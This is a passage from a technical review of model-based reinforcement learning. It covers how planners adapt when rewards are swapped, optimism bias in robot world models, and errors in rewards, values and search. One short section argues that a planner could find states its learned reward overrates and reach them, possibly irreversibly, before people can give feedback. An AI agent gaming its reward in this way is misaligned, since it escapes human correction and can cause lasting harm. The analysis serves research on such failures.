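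PlaNet and DreamerV2 were tested on camera images of a simulated two-jointed arm that has to hold its tip over one of two targets. Both learned the first task, but neither adapted when the reward changed. PlaNet, an earlier relative of Dreamer, has no policy network or value function. It searches for actions with the cross-entropy method (CEM), using 4,000 candidate action sequences in each of 25 rounds and a horizon of 50 steps in this test. DreamerV2 trains a policy inside its model.

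Both agents train their models on a *replay buffer*, a store of recorded experience. When the agents kept all their old data, the reward model overestimated the reward at T1. Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, found that DreamerV2 still predicted about 2.5 for T1, when the correct value was 1. An even mix of old and new rewards would average 2.5. The average would fall below T2's reward of 2 only if fewer than a third of the samples were old. A planner with this reward model chooses T1 because T1 has the higher predicted reward. DreamerV2 continued to choose the wrong target when it kept all its data, even after long training with starting positions everywhere.

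In a second version, the researchers emptied the buffer when the reward changed and refilled it with 50 episodes of random movement. This gave the agents an advantage, since they would not normally know when the reward had changed. The reward model now predicted T1 correctly, but its predictions for the rest of the environment became completely wrong. Neural networks often lose old knowledge when they train only on new data, which is called *catastrophic forgetting*.

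Wan and colleagues thus identified four causes of failure:

| Cause | Where it lies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Values change only where the agent is | Value function | Second grid method; probably MuZero |
| Predictions depend on the old policy | Dynamics model and multi-step reward predictions | Two-step grid model |
| Old data interferes with new data | Reward model | PlaNet and DreamerV2 with all data kept |
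| The model forgets places it no longer sees | Reward model, and possibly the dynamics model | PlaNet and DreamerV2 with data cleared |

The experiments on PlaNet and DreamerV2 show errors only in predicted rewards, so they leave unclear how much the dynamics models also deteriorated after the researchers cleared the data.

### Removing only the outdated data

Forgetting is less of a problem if each new observation changes the model's predictions for only a few similar states. Wan and colleagues built an agent with a linear model that had this property, and it updated the values of states visited earlier as well as the current one. The agent adapted almost perfectly on Mountain Car, even when half the cart's actions were replaced by random ones. A version with neural networks failed at every buffer size they tried.

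Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues solved this by changing which data the agent deletes. An ordinary buffer deletes its oldest data when it is full, wherever they came from. Their *local forgetting* buffer works like this:

1. **Learn what is near.** From random movements, a network f learns to place states close together if one action connects them, and to keep other states apart.
2. **Find the neighbours.** For each new observation from state s, the agent finds all stored observations whose states sᵢ satisfy ‖f(s) − f(sᵢ)‖ < D, for a fixed distance D.
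3. **Delete the oldest neighbour.** If there are already N or more of these, the agent removes the oldest.
4. **Store the new observation.**

The buffer replaces old data from the zone around T1 with new data from that zone and keeps the rest. On Mountain Car, a neural-network agent with this buffer came close to the best possible return after the swap. The buffer held about 30,000 observations. An agent with the best ordinary buffer still failed, even though that buffer held 4.5 million.

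PlaNet and DreamerV2 also adapted with local forgetting. They train on whole sequences, so the researchers deleted only the outdated rewards and kept the surrounding images and actions, which still showed correctly how the arm moves. However, the tests were small. Exploration was easy, only the reward changed, and a target was about 25 actions away on average.

On a small grid seen as an image, two agents with very large ordinary buffers adapted at first and then got worse. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues attribute this to the gradual loss of old data, but one of those buffers kept everything. *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup, 2024) describes a problem that may explain the decline. An agent that samples its buffer at random trains mostly on the most common data, which increasingly comes from the zone during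 the second phase.

The proposed solution is to use *partial models*, each responsible for one part of the environment. The agent groups states by their rewards, which in these tests always produced three groups: T1, T2 and everything else. When a reward doesn't fit what the agent has seen before, it deletes the old data for that group and retrains only the corresponding model. Three complete models took three times as much memory and time as one. A lighter version, with one shared dynamics model and three reward predictors, takes about as much as an ordinary agent.

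Both versions adapted much faster than local forgetting, and the one that needs less computation also worked with PlaNet and Dreamer. The results were similar with noise added to the rewards and the zone around T1 made slippery after the change. The slippery zone is a weak test of adapting to new dynamics, because the version that needs less computation did well even though it freezes its dynamics model after the change. Grouping states by reward also suits this test unusually well, and would be harder if the reward varied smoothly across the environment.

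### DreamerV3 and later work

The October 2026 review *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues) still relies on the 2022 results for PlaNet and DreamerV2. Even Alver and colleagues took their ordinary Dreamer agents from the 2023 study, which used DreamerV2. It is therefore unknown whether DreamerV3 or TD-MPC2 would pass the test.

Recent studies have mostly changed the dynamics rather than the reward. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) reports that DreamerV3 needed about 10,000 steps to adapt to a change in how a real model car drives, and leaves changes of reward to future work. The agent in *Changepoint-Aware World Models* (2026) discards old data when the error of its dynamics model rises. A change in reward alone would probably not trigger this, since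 the dynamics predictions would still be right. *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that, for the same change in dynamics, discarding old data can work better if the change is permanent, while keeping it can work better if the change recurs.

The closest evidence on DreamerV3 comes from *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets* (Nijjer, 2026). Nijjer trained the agent on four small grid tasks in turn, keeping all the data. In all three runs, it lost some of its skill at the second task, ending with an average return between 0.25 and 0.51, below the pass mark of 0.6. The failure was in the policy, as the reward model still identified success in that task as well as before. Further training inside the frozen world model did not reliably restore the skill, but training the policy to imitate its own best predicted rollouts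 restored it in every run, with no new experience.

A Dreamer agent can therefore fail to follow a reward that its own reward model predicts correctly. This doesn't show that DreamerV3 would predict the right rewards in the LoCA test, because Nijjer's tasks had different layouts, so keeping old data did not give the model conflicting rewards for the same place.

### When the agent receives the new reward directly

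These agents may fail because they have to discover the new reward for themselves. In reward swapping, someone supplies it, so the planner has no learned reward model that could mix old and new rewards or forget the reward at T2. If it also has no stored value function, it has no outdated values either. PlaNet with a correct reward formula would need only an accurate dynamics model, although nobody seems to have run the LoCA test this way.

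Even with the new reward supplied, the two-step model would still predict movements under the old policy, and an agent such as TD-MPC2 would still have its old value function. The dynamics model can also forget what it learned earlier.

*Continual Reinforcement Learning by Planning with Online World Models* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) measured this last problem. Six tasks, such as opening a door and pressing a button, were placed in a circle around a simulated robot arm. The agents faced the tasks one after another, received each new reward function directly and planned with CEM. They kept collecting data and training their dynamics models throughout. The table gives the average success rate over all six tasks at the end.

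| Agent | Average success |
|---|---|
| Planner, neural model trained only on current data | 24.9% |
| Planner, neural model trained on all data | 73.1% |
| Planner, sparse model updated after every step | 72.9% |
| Model-free agent trained on all data | 41.5% |

Every planner learned each new task well while working on it, which supports the reply. But the neural model trained only on current data soon failed at the earlier tasks, even though the planner had the right reward for them. The dynamics were the same for all six tasks, so old data remained correct for training the dynamics model, unlike the old rewards that had misled PlaNet and DreamerV2. An agent that receives its rewards directly can therefore keep all its old data. In this experiment, it needed that data to stay good at earlier tasks, unless it used a model designed not to forget.

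## Do models trained without a reward still carry the aims behind their data?

Models trained without a reward often still carry the aims behind their data, because the data records behaviour directed at a goal. Robot datasets, for example, consist mostly of successful attempts. Models trained on them often predict success for actions that fail when a robot carries them out, a tendency known as *optimism bias*. Training on recorded failures reduces the bias, but so far it has done little to improve robots' performance. How much the bias harms a planner with a new goal is still mostly untested.

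### A target hidden in the dynamics

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Environment Model Learning*, show how a controller's goal can end up inside a dynamics model. A ball moves across a plane, and each action a changes its height y. Leaving out the noise, the true rule is

y′ = y + a.

The controller that produces the data tries to keep the ball near the line y = 62.5, using roughly

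a = (62.5 − y)/15.

In the recordings, y is therefore close to 62.5 − 15a. Putting this into the true rule gives

y′ = 62.5 − 14a.

Both rules fit the recordings almost equally well, because only small random variations in the controller's actions distinguish them. But the second rule wrongly predicts that a stronger upward push leaves the ball lower. When Chen and colleagues changed the action and kept the height fixed, a network with ordinary training responded in the wrong direction.

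The second rule contains the controller's target, 62.5, although the model never received a reward. If the ball is at 47.5 and a planner uses this rule with a new target of 30, it chooses a = (62.5 − 30)/14, or about 2.3, and the ball rises, away from the target. With the old target, the planner chooses a = 0, and the ball stays at 47.5 instead of moving to 62.5.

The researchers also measured the network's prediction error on data from controllers with other target lines. The error was small for the original line and much larger for lines far from it. They tested only prediction, not planning, but they used the kind of behaviour a new goal would produce. Their own method, GALILEO, gives more weight to the recorded transitions that matter most for policies the model predicts badly. It was slightly less accurate than the network for the original line and far more accurate for distant ones.

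In this example, the model sees everything the controller reacts to. If the recordings omit some of that information, reweighting the data may not help. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) gives a sports example in which the missing variable is a player's health. Suppose a robot's operator grips firmly only when a cup feels slippery, which the camera can't show. In the recordings, slips would then follow firm grips more often than loose ones, and a model could learn that gripping firmly causes slipping. More recordings from the same operator would not correct this, but trying both grips at random would.

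### One action per context

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, make a simpler argument that needs no hidden variable. Suppose that the data contains only one action for each context x, where x includes the recent images and the task. The argument has three steps:

1. **Take any predictor.** Let f(x, a) predict success from the context and the action.
2. **Remove the action.** If the demonstrator always chooses π(x), define h(x) = f(x, π(x)), which depends on the context alone.
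3. **Compare the losses.** Every recorded action equals π(x), so f and h make the same predictions on the data and have the same training loss.

A model can therefore fit every recorded outcome without learning what any other action would do. If the gripper always closes once it surrounds a cup, the model can predict the lift from the gripper's position alone. A model trained on demonstrations can ignore whatever the demonstrators never varied, much as a value-equivalent model can ignore whatever doesn't affect the reward.

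Xu and colleagues also show how different data would change this. Suppose the data includes pairs with the same context, in which one action succeeds and another fails. A predictor that ignores the action has to give both the same probability of success. Its best choice is one half, which gives a logistic loss of 2 log 2, or about 1.39, per pair. A predictor that separates the two actions by Δ in log-odds can reduce the loss to 2 log(1 + e^(−Δ/2)), or about 0.25 at Δ = 4, so training then pushes the predictor to use the action.

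The argument shows that a model can ignore actions, but training may not produce such a model. A network may generalize across similar contexts, and demonstrators don't always act the same way in the same place.

Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, describe a direct test for this problem, which is to shuffle the actions among the examples and check how much the prediction error rises. If the error hardly changes, the model works more like a video generator than a simulator. They attribute the problem to poor coverage. This fits the argument by Xu and colleagues, since a demonstrator with one goal leaves most actions untried. But poor coverage alone doesn't explain why the model would err towards predicting success.

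### MiraBench

*MiraBench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) measured how robot world models respond to actions that should fail. The researchers changed the robot's actions in recorded tasks, such as putting an apple in a crate, in one of six ways: a weak grip, an early release, a slip while carrying, shaking arms, a tilted wrist or an overshoot. Each model generated one video for the original actions and one for the changed actions, starting from the same image. A vision-language model then compared seven frames from the last fifth of the two videos. If most frames showed the object in the same place or state in both videos, the prediction was counted as optimistic. These verdicts matched human judgments in 88 per cent of clear cases.

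The researchers tested 12 model configurations. Half received the actions as numbers, and half received a written description.

| Model | Input | Normal task completed in the video | Counted as optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamDojo, 2B | Numbers | 14% | 51% |
| DreamDojo-GR1, 2B | Numbers | 92% | 77% |
| DreamDojo, 14B | Numbers | 18% | 87% |
| DreamDojo-GR1, 14B | Numbers | 92% | 87% |
| Cosmos-GR1, 2B | Numbers | 68% | 83% |
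| Cosmos-GR1, 14B | Numbers | 54% | 85% |
| Cosmos-GR1, 14B | Text | 76% | 69% |
| Wan 2.1 | Text | 58% | 13% |
| Wan 2.2 | Text | 92% | 44% |
| Happy Horse | Text | 96% | 44% |
| WanX | Text | 70% | 54% |
| Kling 3.0 Omni | Text | 100% | 64% |

The models with "GR1" in their names were trained further on recordings of a humanoid robot. This raised the smaller DreamDojo model's task completion from 14 to 92 per cent and its optimism from 51 to 77 per cent. Such increases would be expected if demonstrations teach a model to predict success. The larger model's optimism was 87 per cent both before and after this training.

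However, the scores probably measure insensitivity to actions better than predicted success. The test counts any two videos that end alike as "optimistic", even if both show failures. Before its further training, the larger DreamDojo model completed the normal task in only 18 per cent of its videos, so most of its "optimistic" predictions can hardly have been successes. A low score can also reflect a model's inability to generate a successful video. In one of Wan 2.1's cases, even the video of the normal task showed a failure, so there was no success to repeat.

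Yang and colleagues also assumed that the changed actions would fail and did not run them. Xu and colleagues later ran 1,680 sequences with the same six kinds of change in a simulator, and 1,196 of them still succeeded. Only 14 per cent failed when the change had a strength of 0.4, and 37 per cent failed at 0.6. *MiraBench* uses 0.5, though its robots and tasks are different. Some of the written descriptions don't clearly describe a failure either. In the one for a tilted wrist, the robot awkwardly carries the apple to place it in the crate.

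One case avoids these problems. Wan 2.2 was asked for a video of a robot trying and failing to lift a milk carton, but in the video it made, the robot lifts the carton cleanly and the carton looks normal throughout. Wan 2.2 learned from internet video and had no training on robot manipulation, so robot demonstrations can't be the cause. Internet videos may also favour success, or the model may handle the word "failed" badly.

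### Four released models and a repair

In their main tests, Xu and colleagues ran the changed actions, so they knew which ones really failed. They examined three released versions of Cosmos Policy, which predicts the value of future states, and one of Ctrl-World, which predicts camera video from actions.

On LIBERO-Goal, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, Cosmos Policy gave successful action sequences an average value of 0.603 and failing ones 0.601. In the version for a two-armed robot, the predicted value changed by less than 0.01 when the researchers froze the actions, reversed their order or opened both grippers. They did not run the edited actions, but it is hard to believe that all three edits would leave the chance of success unchanged. After Ctrl-World was adapted to a real robot arm using only successful demonstrations, its predictions looked more like success than failure for 65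 of 71 failed attempts.

Their repair, CureWM, changes only the training data:

1. **Change a success.** The researchers take a successful demonstration and alter its actions from some point on, at several strengths.
2. **Run it.** The simulator or the robot carries out the altered sequence, which may succeed or fail.
3. **Keep both outcomes.** For LIBERO-Goal, this produced 242 failures and 580 successes.
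4. **Train further.** The model continues training on these recordings together with its original data, with the same architecture and loss.

The next table compares CureWM with a model that had the same amount of further training on the original data. Optimism is the share of failing sequences with a predicted value above 0.5. AUROC measures how well the predicted values separate successful from failing sequences, and random guessing would score 0.5.

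| Tasks | Optimism | AUROC | Successes called failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Goal | 80% → 30% | 0.50 → 0.74 | 31% → 38% |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 64% → 48% | 0.52 → 0.63 | 36% → 35% |
| LIBERO-Object | 54% → 37% | 0.47 → 0.59 | 57% → 59% |
| LIBERO-10 | 3% → 3% | 0.48 → 0.49 | 99% → 99% |

All the altered recordings came from LIBERO-Goal. The repair partly carried over to two other groups of tasks but barely affected LIBERO-10. Nearly every predicted value on LIBERO-10 was below 0.5, so the predictions showed almost no optimism, but they still did not distinguish success from failure.

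The 30 per cent for LIBERO-Goal also comes from the best of four training runs, which averaged 38 per cent. Most of the test sequences were variations of demonstrations in the original training data. Only 53 of the 484 failures came from demonstrations that the model had not been trained on.

On a real robot arm that had to pick up and place a cup, repairing the model reduced the number of optimistic predictions from 27 to 10 across 30 failing sequences. A prediction counted as optimistic if it was closer to the recorded success than to the recorded failure. Three people also judged predicted videos for 15 of these sequences without knowing which model had made them. By majority vote, they saw success in eight videos from the original model and in none from the repaired one. The distance measure gave 13 and 6 for the same sequences, so it overstates optimism, but both methods show an improvement.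 Repairing the model on the cup task did not help it predict failures at picking up a cube.

### Which failures help

Cosmos Policy was optimistic even though 300 of the 2,000 recordings in its original LIBERO data were failed attempts. Repeating those attempts more often during training lowered its optimism only from 80 to 78 per cent.

Xu and colleagues then compared 140 new failures of the robot's own policy with 140 failures from altered demonstrations, keeping the rest of the training the same. The average gap between the values of successful and failing sequences was 0.014 with the policy's failures and 0.124 with the altered demonstrations. This fits the argument about pairs, because an altered demonstration shares its beginning with a success. But the two sets also differed in how and when the attempts failed.

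Lower optimism isn't enough by itself, because a model can also undervalue actions that succeed. When the researchers labelled every altered sequence a failure, including the 580 that succeeded, optimism on the training failures fell to 10 per cent, but the average value for successful actions also fell, to 0.15.

The repair did not improve control. Average task success on LIBERO was 96.6 per cent with CureWM and 96.8 per cent without it. On RoboCasa's simulated kitchen tasks, 5,000 steps of training with altered grasping attempts reduced success at opening a drawer from 28 of 30 attempts to 17. After 20,000 steps, it had risen to 26.

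For reward swapping, the predicted images matter more than the predicted values, because the values apply only to the training tasks and a new reward would have to rate the images. The images improved much less than the values. On the first 231 test failures, optimism fell from 73 to 28 per cent in the values but only from 56 to 45 per cent in the images. For tilted wrists, the images still looked like success in 82 per cent of failures.

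### Data from many goals

A robot can also collect more varied data by pursuing many goals and often failing. In *PlayWorld*, Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026) used a vision-language model to propose tasks for a robot arm, such as pushing or stacking an object, and a policy to attempt them without supervision. They trained one video model on six hours of this play and another on six hours of human demonstrations.

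The play and demonstration models predicted successful attempts about equally well, with image errors of 0.082 and 0.084. The difference was larger for missed grasps (0.066 versus 0.080) and collisions (0.074 versus 0.086). The comparison models most often erred by predicting a success that did not happen. A policy trained inside the demonstration model exploited failures that the model had missed, and its success on the real robot fell, while policies trained inside the play model improved.

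Play is still goal-seeking behaviour, so data can be useful even when it reflects people's aims. But variety alone isn't enough. Models trained on human play, in which people handled the objects freely, were the worst at predicting how well different policies would do. Yin and colleagues suggest that this play was too unlike the policies' behaviour.

Other results support the link between failure data and optimism. The model in *Learning Visual Feature-Based World Models via Residual Latent Action* (2026) predicted false successes under noisy actions, and training on noisy data reduced the problem. Adding 8,000 failed attempts at a pushing task slightly raised the average success rate of policies trained inside the model, from 17.3 to 18.5 per cent. The same recordings made an imitation policy worse, because it copied the failures. *WorldGuide* (2026) also adds failures, taken from noisy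 control and half-trained policies, to reduce optimism.

Training on successes doesn't always produce this bias. *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) describes a model that still generated realistic failures, such as stopping short of the target, after being fine-tuned only on successful demonstrations from one dataset. The paper supports this with examples rather than failure rates, and the model may have learned about failures before fine-tuning.

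### When the new goal is to prevent the demonstrated result

One might expect a model with this bias to mislead a planner most when the new goal is the opposite of the demonstrators'. Suppose the demonstrators always used a firm grip to lift a cup, which works 95 per cent of the time. A loose grip works only 10 per cent of the time, but the model predicts 90 per cent for both.

| Goal | Firm grip | Loose grip | Predicted for both |
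|---|---|---|---|
| Lift the cup | 95% | 10% | 90% |
| Leave it on the table | 5% | 90% | 10% |

The model can't rank the two grips under either goal. A planner that chooses at random falls short of the best option by an average of 42.5 points under each goal. But many planners start from a policy trained on the demonstrations, and these tend to use the firm grip, which is the best choice for lifting the cup and the worst for leaving it. Under the old goal, the demonstrators' habits hide the model's error, much as MuZero's policy prior does.

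Because the model underrates the loose grip under the new goal, the planner misses a plan that would work rather than exploiting the model. The robot whose model predicts a wall where there is a door fails in the same way.

Exploitation is more likely when the new goal is to avoid an accident that the demonstrators also avoided. If no cup falls in the recordings, the model may predict that no cup will fall, however carelessly the robot moves. A penalty for dropping the cup then doesn't change the ranking of plans, and the planner may choose a fast, careless plan that the model wrongly predicts is safe. Robots probably receive goals of this kind, such as moving a cup without breaking a vase, more often than goals that reverse a demonstration.

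None of these studies gave a planner the goal of avoiding or undoing the result the demonstrators wanted. Chen and colleagues' moving target line comes close, but they used it to test only predictions. The door-closing task in *COMBO* is closer to undoing a result, because its data came from a robot that had learned to open the door. But some of those recordings already counted as successes at closing it, and polished demonstrations might not include such successes.

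A direct test would be to train a model on successful demonstrations, then have a planner try both to produce and to prevent the demonstrated result from the same starting points. The planner would have to search for its own actions. If it only chose between a recorded success and a recorded failure, testing the second goal would add no information, because a model that ranks the pair correctly for one goal also ranks it correctly for the opposite goal.

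## When a plan fails, is the dynamics model always to blame?

No, a plan can also fail because the reward function scores predicted states incorrectly, because the value function misestimates the return after the last predicted step, or because the search never evaluates a good plan. Some agents fail even when researchers replace the learned dynamics with the true ones. Judging only by the agent's behavior, an observer could mistake these failures for exploitation of the dynamics model, but a more accurate model may not fix them.

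### The reward of an impossible state

A flawed model predicts states that never occur, and nothing determines what reward they should get. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) illustrates this with a simple video game in which a spaceship fires at three targets. The player loses 1 point for each shot and gains 10 for a hit, or 20 if the hit is in the centre. The model predicts each pixel from a patch of the previous image, but the patch is too small to get explosions right. After a hit in the centre, the model predicts a misshapen explosion that never appears in the real game.

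A hand-written reward function that checks for the correct explosion gives this image 0, so shooting only loses points in the model. The planner would do better if the image were worth 20. Data from the game isn't enough to determine this, because a function could give the image any reward and still give the correct reward for every real image.

Talvitie derived an error bound that covers such states. Suppose that the environment is deterministic and that the plan fixes its actions in advance, as a CEM plan does. Run the same actions in the environment and in the model, and let sₜ be the real state at step t and zₜ the model's state. The two returns differ only through the rewards at each step, so

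|predicted return − true return| ≤ Σ γᵗ E|R̂(zₜ, aₜ) − R(sₜ, aₜ)|.

The right-hand side of the new bound is the *hallucinated reward error*. It has no separate term for errors in the dynamics, so wrong predicted states don't increase it as long as each gets the reward that the real state would have earned. The more common bound adds the reward's error on real states to a term that treats every wrong state as if its reward were as wrong as possible. Talvitie proved that the new bound is never larger than the common one.

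The remedy is to train the reward predictor on the model's own predicted states. The agent runs the same actions in the model and the environment, and the predictor learns to map each predicted state to the reward the environment gave at that step. In the game with the small patch, planning failed with the hand-written reward and did poorly with a predictor trained only on real images. With a predictor trained on predicted images, it did about as well as planning with a perfect model. The dynamics model also had to be trained on its own predictions, which had not been enough without the new reward predictor.

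The dynamics model was still wrong about explosions, so it was part of the cause, but changing the reward was enough to repair the plans. This makes reward swapping harder, because each new reward needs its own predictor. If the agent has stored pairs of real and predicted states, a formula for the new reward could label the real states without the agent having to move again. However, the stored pairs may not include the states that matter for the new goal.

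### Goal distances and learned reward predictors

When the reward is the distance to a goal image, the encoder that defines this distance may have been trained only on real images. Jia and colleagues tested how well the distance separated successful from failed plans on Metaworld's simulated arm tasks. It worked well when computed on the image that the simulator actually reached (AUROC 0.94, where 0.5 is guessing), but was nearly useless when computed on the model's prediction of that image (0.54). The test doesn't show whether the predictions lacked the information needed to tell success from failure or the distance failed to reflect it. Training a reward on the predicted states, as Talvitie did, could distinguish the two.

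A learned reward can also be wrong about real states when the goals or surroundings are new. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States*, trained language models to estimate progress in five text environments, including household tasks, online shopping and stacking blocks. They measured the error as

√((1 − ρ)/2),

where ρ is the correlation between predicted and true rewards. The error is 0 for perfect agreement and about 0.71 for no correlation.

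The reported error grew by 138 per cent in new domains. Averaging the published scores for reward predictors trained on one environment gives a smaller increase, but the error still roughly doubles, from 0.29 in that environment to 0.60 in the others. A baseline that assumes steady progress does better, at 0.54. The predictor trained on shopping had no correlation with the true reward in three of the other four environments. Training on all five lowered the average error to 0.28, so the predictors could learn these rewards but didn't generalize to environments they hadn't been trained on.

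StateFactory is an alternative that needs no reward training. A language model lists the objects in the current state and in the goal, along with attributes such as location. The reward is high if each object in the goal has a close match in the current state. StateFactory's error was 60 per cent lower than that of an existing reward model and 8 per cent lower than that of a language model asked to judge progress directly. These tests used recorded observations, so they measure transfer to new goals but not errors on a world model's flawed predictions.

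### A vision-language model as judge

RAW-Dream, from *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), combines a world model and a judge, neither of which was trained for the target tasks. The world model learned from noisy attempts at 90 simulated robot-arm tasks. For each new task, a policy first learns from one demonstration and then practises inside the frozen world model. The judge, a general vision-language model called Qwen3-VL, checks whether the robot completes the written task in each predicted video. Changing the task description in the judge's instructions swaps the reward.

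The policy may find actions that produce a false success in the world model's video. To filter these out, RAW-Dream repeats every apparently successful sequence of actions in the world model with different random noise, and discards the attempt if the judge labels the second video a failure. Average success on four groups of new tasks rose from 43.4 per cent before training in the world model to 49.4 without the filter and 52.3 with it. The filter can catch only errors that depend on the noise, because both videos pass if the model predicts the same false success every time.

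In the next table, the researchers improve the world model in two stages and keep the judge the same. The last column shows training in the simulator itself, with the true reward and about 2,500 attempts per group.

| New tasks | Before practice | No target data in model | 10 demonstrations added | 500 attempts added | Simulator, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrangements | 54.6% | 65.8% | 73.2% | 82.0% | 68.8% |
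| Objects | 46.4% | 47.2% | 60.2% | 79.8% | 78.8% |
| Goals | 52.2% | 60.2% | 58.4% | 63.4% | 65.2% |
| Long tasks | 20.2% | 35.8% | 36.6% | 38.6% | 22.4% |

For new objects, the world model was the main obstacle, because success rose steeply as the model improved. For new goals, a better model helped little. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the judge. Even on real videos of these tasks, only 61 per cent of the attempts it labelled successful actually were, and it missed more than three-quarters of the actual successes. But even training with the true dynamics and the true reward gained only 13 points on new goals, so the judge is probably not the whole explanation.

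A reward predictor trained on the ten demonstrations was much worse than the general judge, and practice with it reduced average success to 31.7 per cent. With the general judge and a world model trained on free play, a real robot arm's success rate rose from 50.0 to 71.7 per cent across four tasks.

### Fooling a reward before anyone can correct it

One way to handle errors in a learned reward is to correct them as they appear. The agent does something new, people rate the result, and the reward predictor learns from the rating. This can work for an agent that learns by trial and error, because it has to try a strange behaviour and receive feedback on it before settling on it.

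A planner can search through imagined states for one that the reward predictor overrates, and find a way to reach it, before it has taken any action that people could rate. The first feedback comes after the plan has been carried out. If the result is reversible, people can correct the error after one bad plan, but if it isn't, the correction comes too late. A newly swapped reward is especially vulnerable to this kind of error, because nobody has yet rated the states that a planner will seek under it.

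A more accurate dynamics model makes errors in the reward predictor more harmful. An adversarial plan fails because the agent never reaches the predicted state, but here the agent reaches it and only the predicted reward is wrong. This argument holds only if the reward predictor overrates a state the agent can actually reach, and if a single plan can do serious harm. The experiments on robots and games don't test the second condition, because a bad plan there ruins only one episode.

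### Values at the edge of a short rollout

MOPO and related methods learn a policy and a value function Q from rollouts of only a few steps, which start from recorded states. Each update moves the value of a state and action towards

r + γQ(s′, π(s′)).

If the rollouts can reach a state only on their last step, this formula uses the state's value as a target, but no update ever corrects that value. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) calls these states *edge-of-reach*. Some of their values will be too high by chance. The policy then learns to head for the overvalued states, and the error spreads to the states before them.

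To separate this problem from model error, they replaced the learned dynamics with the true dynamics and kept the short rollouts. They tested MOBILE, a leading method that penalises uncertain predictions much as MOPO does. These penalties all become zero when the model is exact, so the result applies to every method of this kind. Their own method, RAVL, trains several value networks, usually ten, and uses the lowest of their estimates. The table shows averages over three datasets for each simulated body, where a score of 100 is roughly expert level.

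| Body | MOBILE, learned dynamics | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, learned dynamics | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 84.8 | 76.4 | 85.2 | 87.7 |
| Hopper | 107.7 | 31.6 | 101.3 | 103.3 |
| Walker | 97.6 | 7.6 | 94.9 | 97.0 |

Model error can't explain why performance collapsed with the true dynamics. The cheetah lost little performance, however, so short rollouts don't always cause a collapse. Switching to the true dynamics removed both the model's errors and the penalty. The result therefore means that the penalty had been suppressing bad values as well as bad predictions, not that a wrong model is better than a right one.

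Two further tests support this. Without a penalty, the learned values grew beyond 10¹⁰, which at γ = 0.99 would require rewards of about 10⁸ per step, but the rewards in the learned model were below 10 and no higher than the real ones. Sims and colleagues also built a simple environment where a point moves across a plane, again with the true dynamics. Training on 10-step rollouts instead of full 30-step episodes produced a policy that ignored the reward and headed for an arbitrary edge-of-reach state. Correcting the values of just 0.4 per cent of the states solved the problem.

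When MOPO was run without its penalty on relabelled tasks, the ant scored almost nothing under the new reward. Some of that failure may have come from untrained values rather than from exploitation of the dynamics model, which is what it looked like. Sims and colleagues found only a moderate correlation (0.27 to 0.49) between MOPO's penalty and the disagreement among their value networks, and they did not test the relabelled tasks.

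Later work has tried longer rollouts, which give less weight to the value estimated at the end. That weight is γᴴ after H steps, so at γ = 0.99 it is 0.95 after five steps and 0.08 after 256. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, dropped the penalty and let each rollout continue until 100 models disagreed more than they did anywhere in the recorded data. Many rollouts lasted hundreds of steps, and the average score on 12 datasets was 80.1. When a stricter limit cut the rollouts short, the average fell to 22.5 and the estimated values became far too high.

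Long rollouts need a model that stays accurate, though, and *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (2025) also describes this trade-off. Ni and colleagues' method did poorly in mazes, and restoring a penalty nearly doubled its score on one hopper dataset. Planners that only measure the distance to a goal image avoid the edge-of-reach problem because they have no value function.

### Good plans that the search never tries

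*IMWM* (Gao, Han et al., 2026) replaced a goal-image planner's learned model with the true dynamics and kept the same encoder, measure of distance to the goal, and search budget. In a two-room maze, the success rate was 87.7 per cent with the learned model and 85.5 per cent with the true dynamics. On the cube task, it rose from 66.2 to 76.8 per cent, so correct dynamics removed only about a third of the failures.

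In 86 of 87 failed maze episodes and 127 of 139 failed cube episodes, none of the candidate plans the researchers recorded would have reached the goal. Better guidance for the search helped more than perfect predictions did. With the learned model, a search that started from a similar demonstration and used an extra score learned from demonstrations succeeded in 99.2 per cent of maze trials and 94.7 per cent of cube trials.

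Gao and colleagues call these search failures, but the reward may be partly responsible. If a good plan first has to lead away from the goal image, a reward based on distance to that image can steer CEM away from the plan even when every prediction is right.

Jia and colleagues attributed a failure to the search whenever a known solution scored better under the planner's own cost than every plan it had tried. By this test, which keeps the same model, the search caused 29 of DINO-WM's 34 failures on Push-T and none on Metaworld. They also executed 900 candidate plans for each of 64 other Push-T tasks. The planner had failed 20 of these tasks, and even choosing the best candidate every time would have solved only three of those 20. The cause can depend on the model as well as the task. When the researchers reduced the numerical precision of the Push-T models, wrong scores became the main problem.

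### Substitutions that tell the causes apart

Replacing one part of the planner at a time can narrow down the cause of a failure. The cause also affects whether the failure counts as a failure of goal or of capability.

| Substitution | If plans now succeed | If plans still fail |
|---|---|---|
| True dynamics for the learned model | The dynamics model was wrong | Suspect the reward, the end values or the search |
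| True reward for a learned one | The learned reward was wrong | Suspect the other parts, or a true reward that misreads predicted states |
| Reward trained on predicted states | The old reward did not fit the model's errors | Predictions may lack the information the reward needs |
| Correct values at the end of rollouts | The end values were wrong | Suspect the dynamics, the reward or the search |
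| Longer search | The search was too weak | If only the predicted score improves, the scoring is wrong |

A plan can fail for several reasons, so a substitution that helps doesn't rule out other causes. The substitution may also change more than intended, as when switching to the true dynamics also removed MOBILE's penalty.

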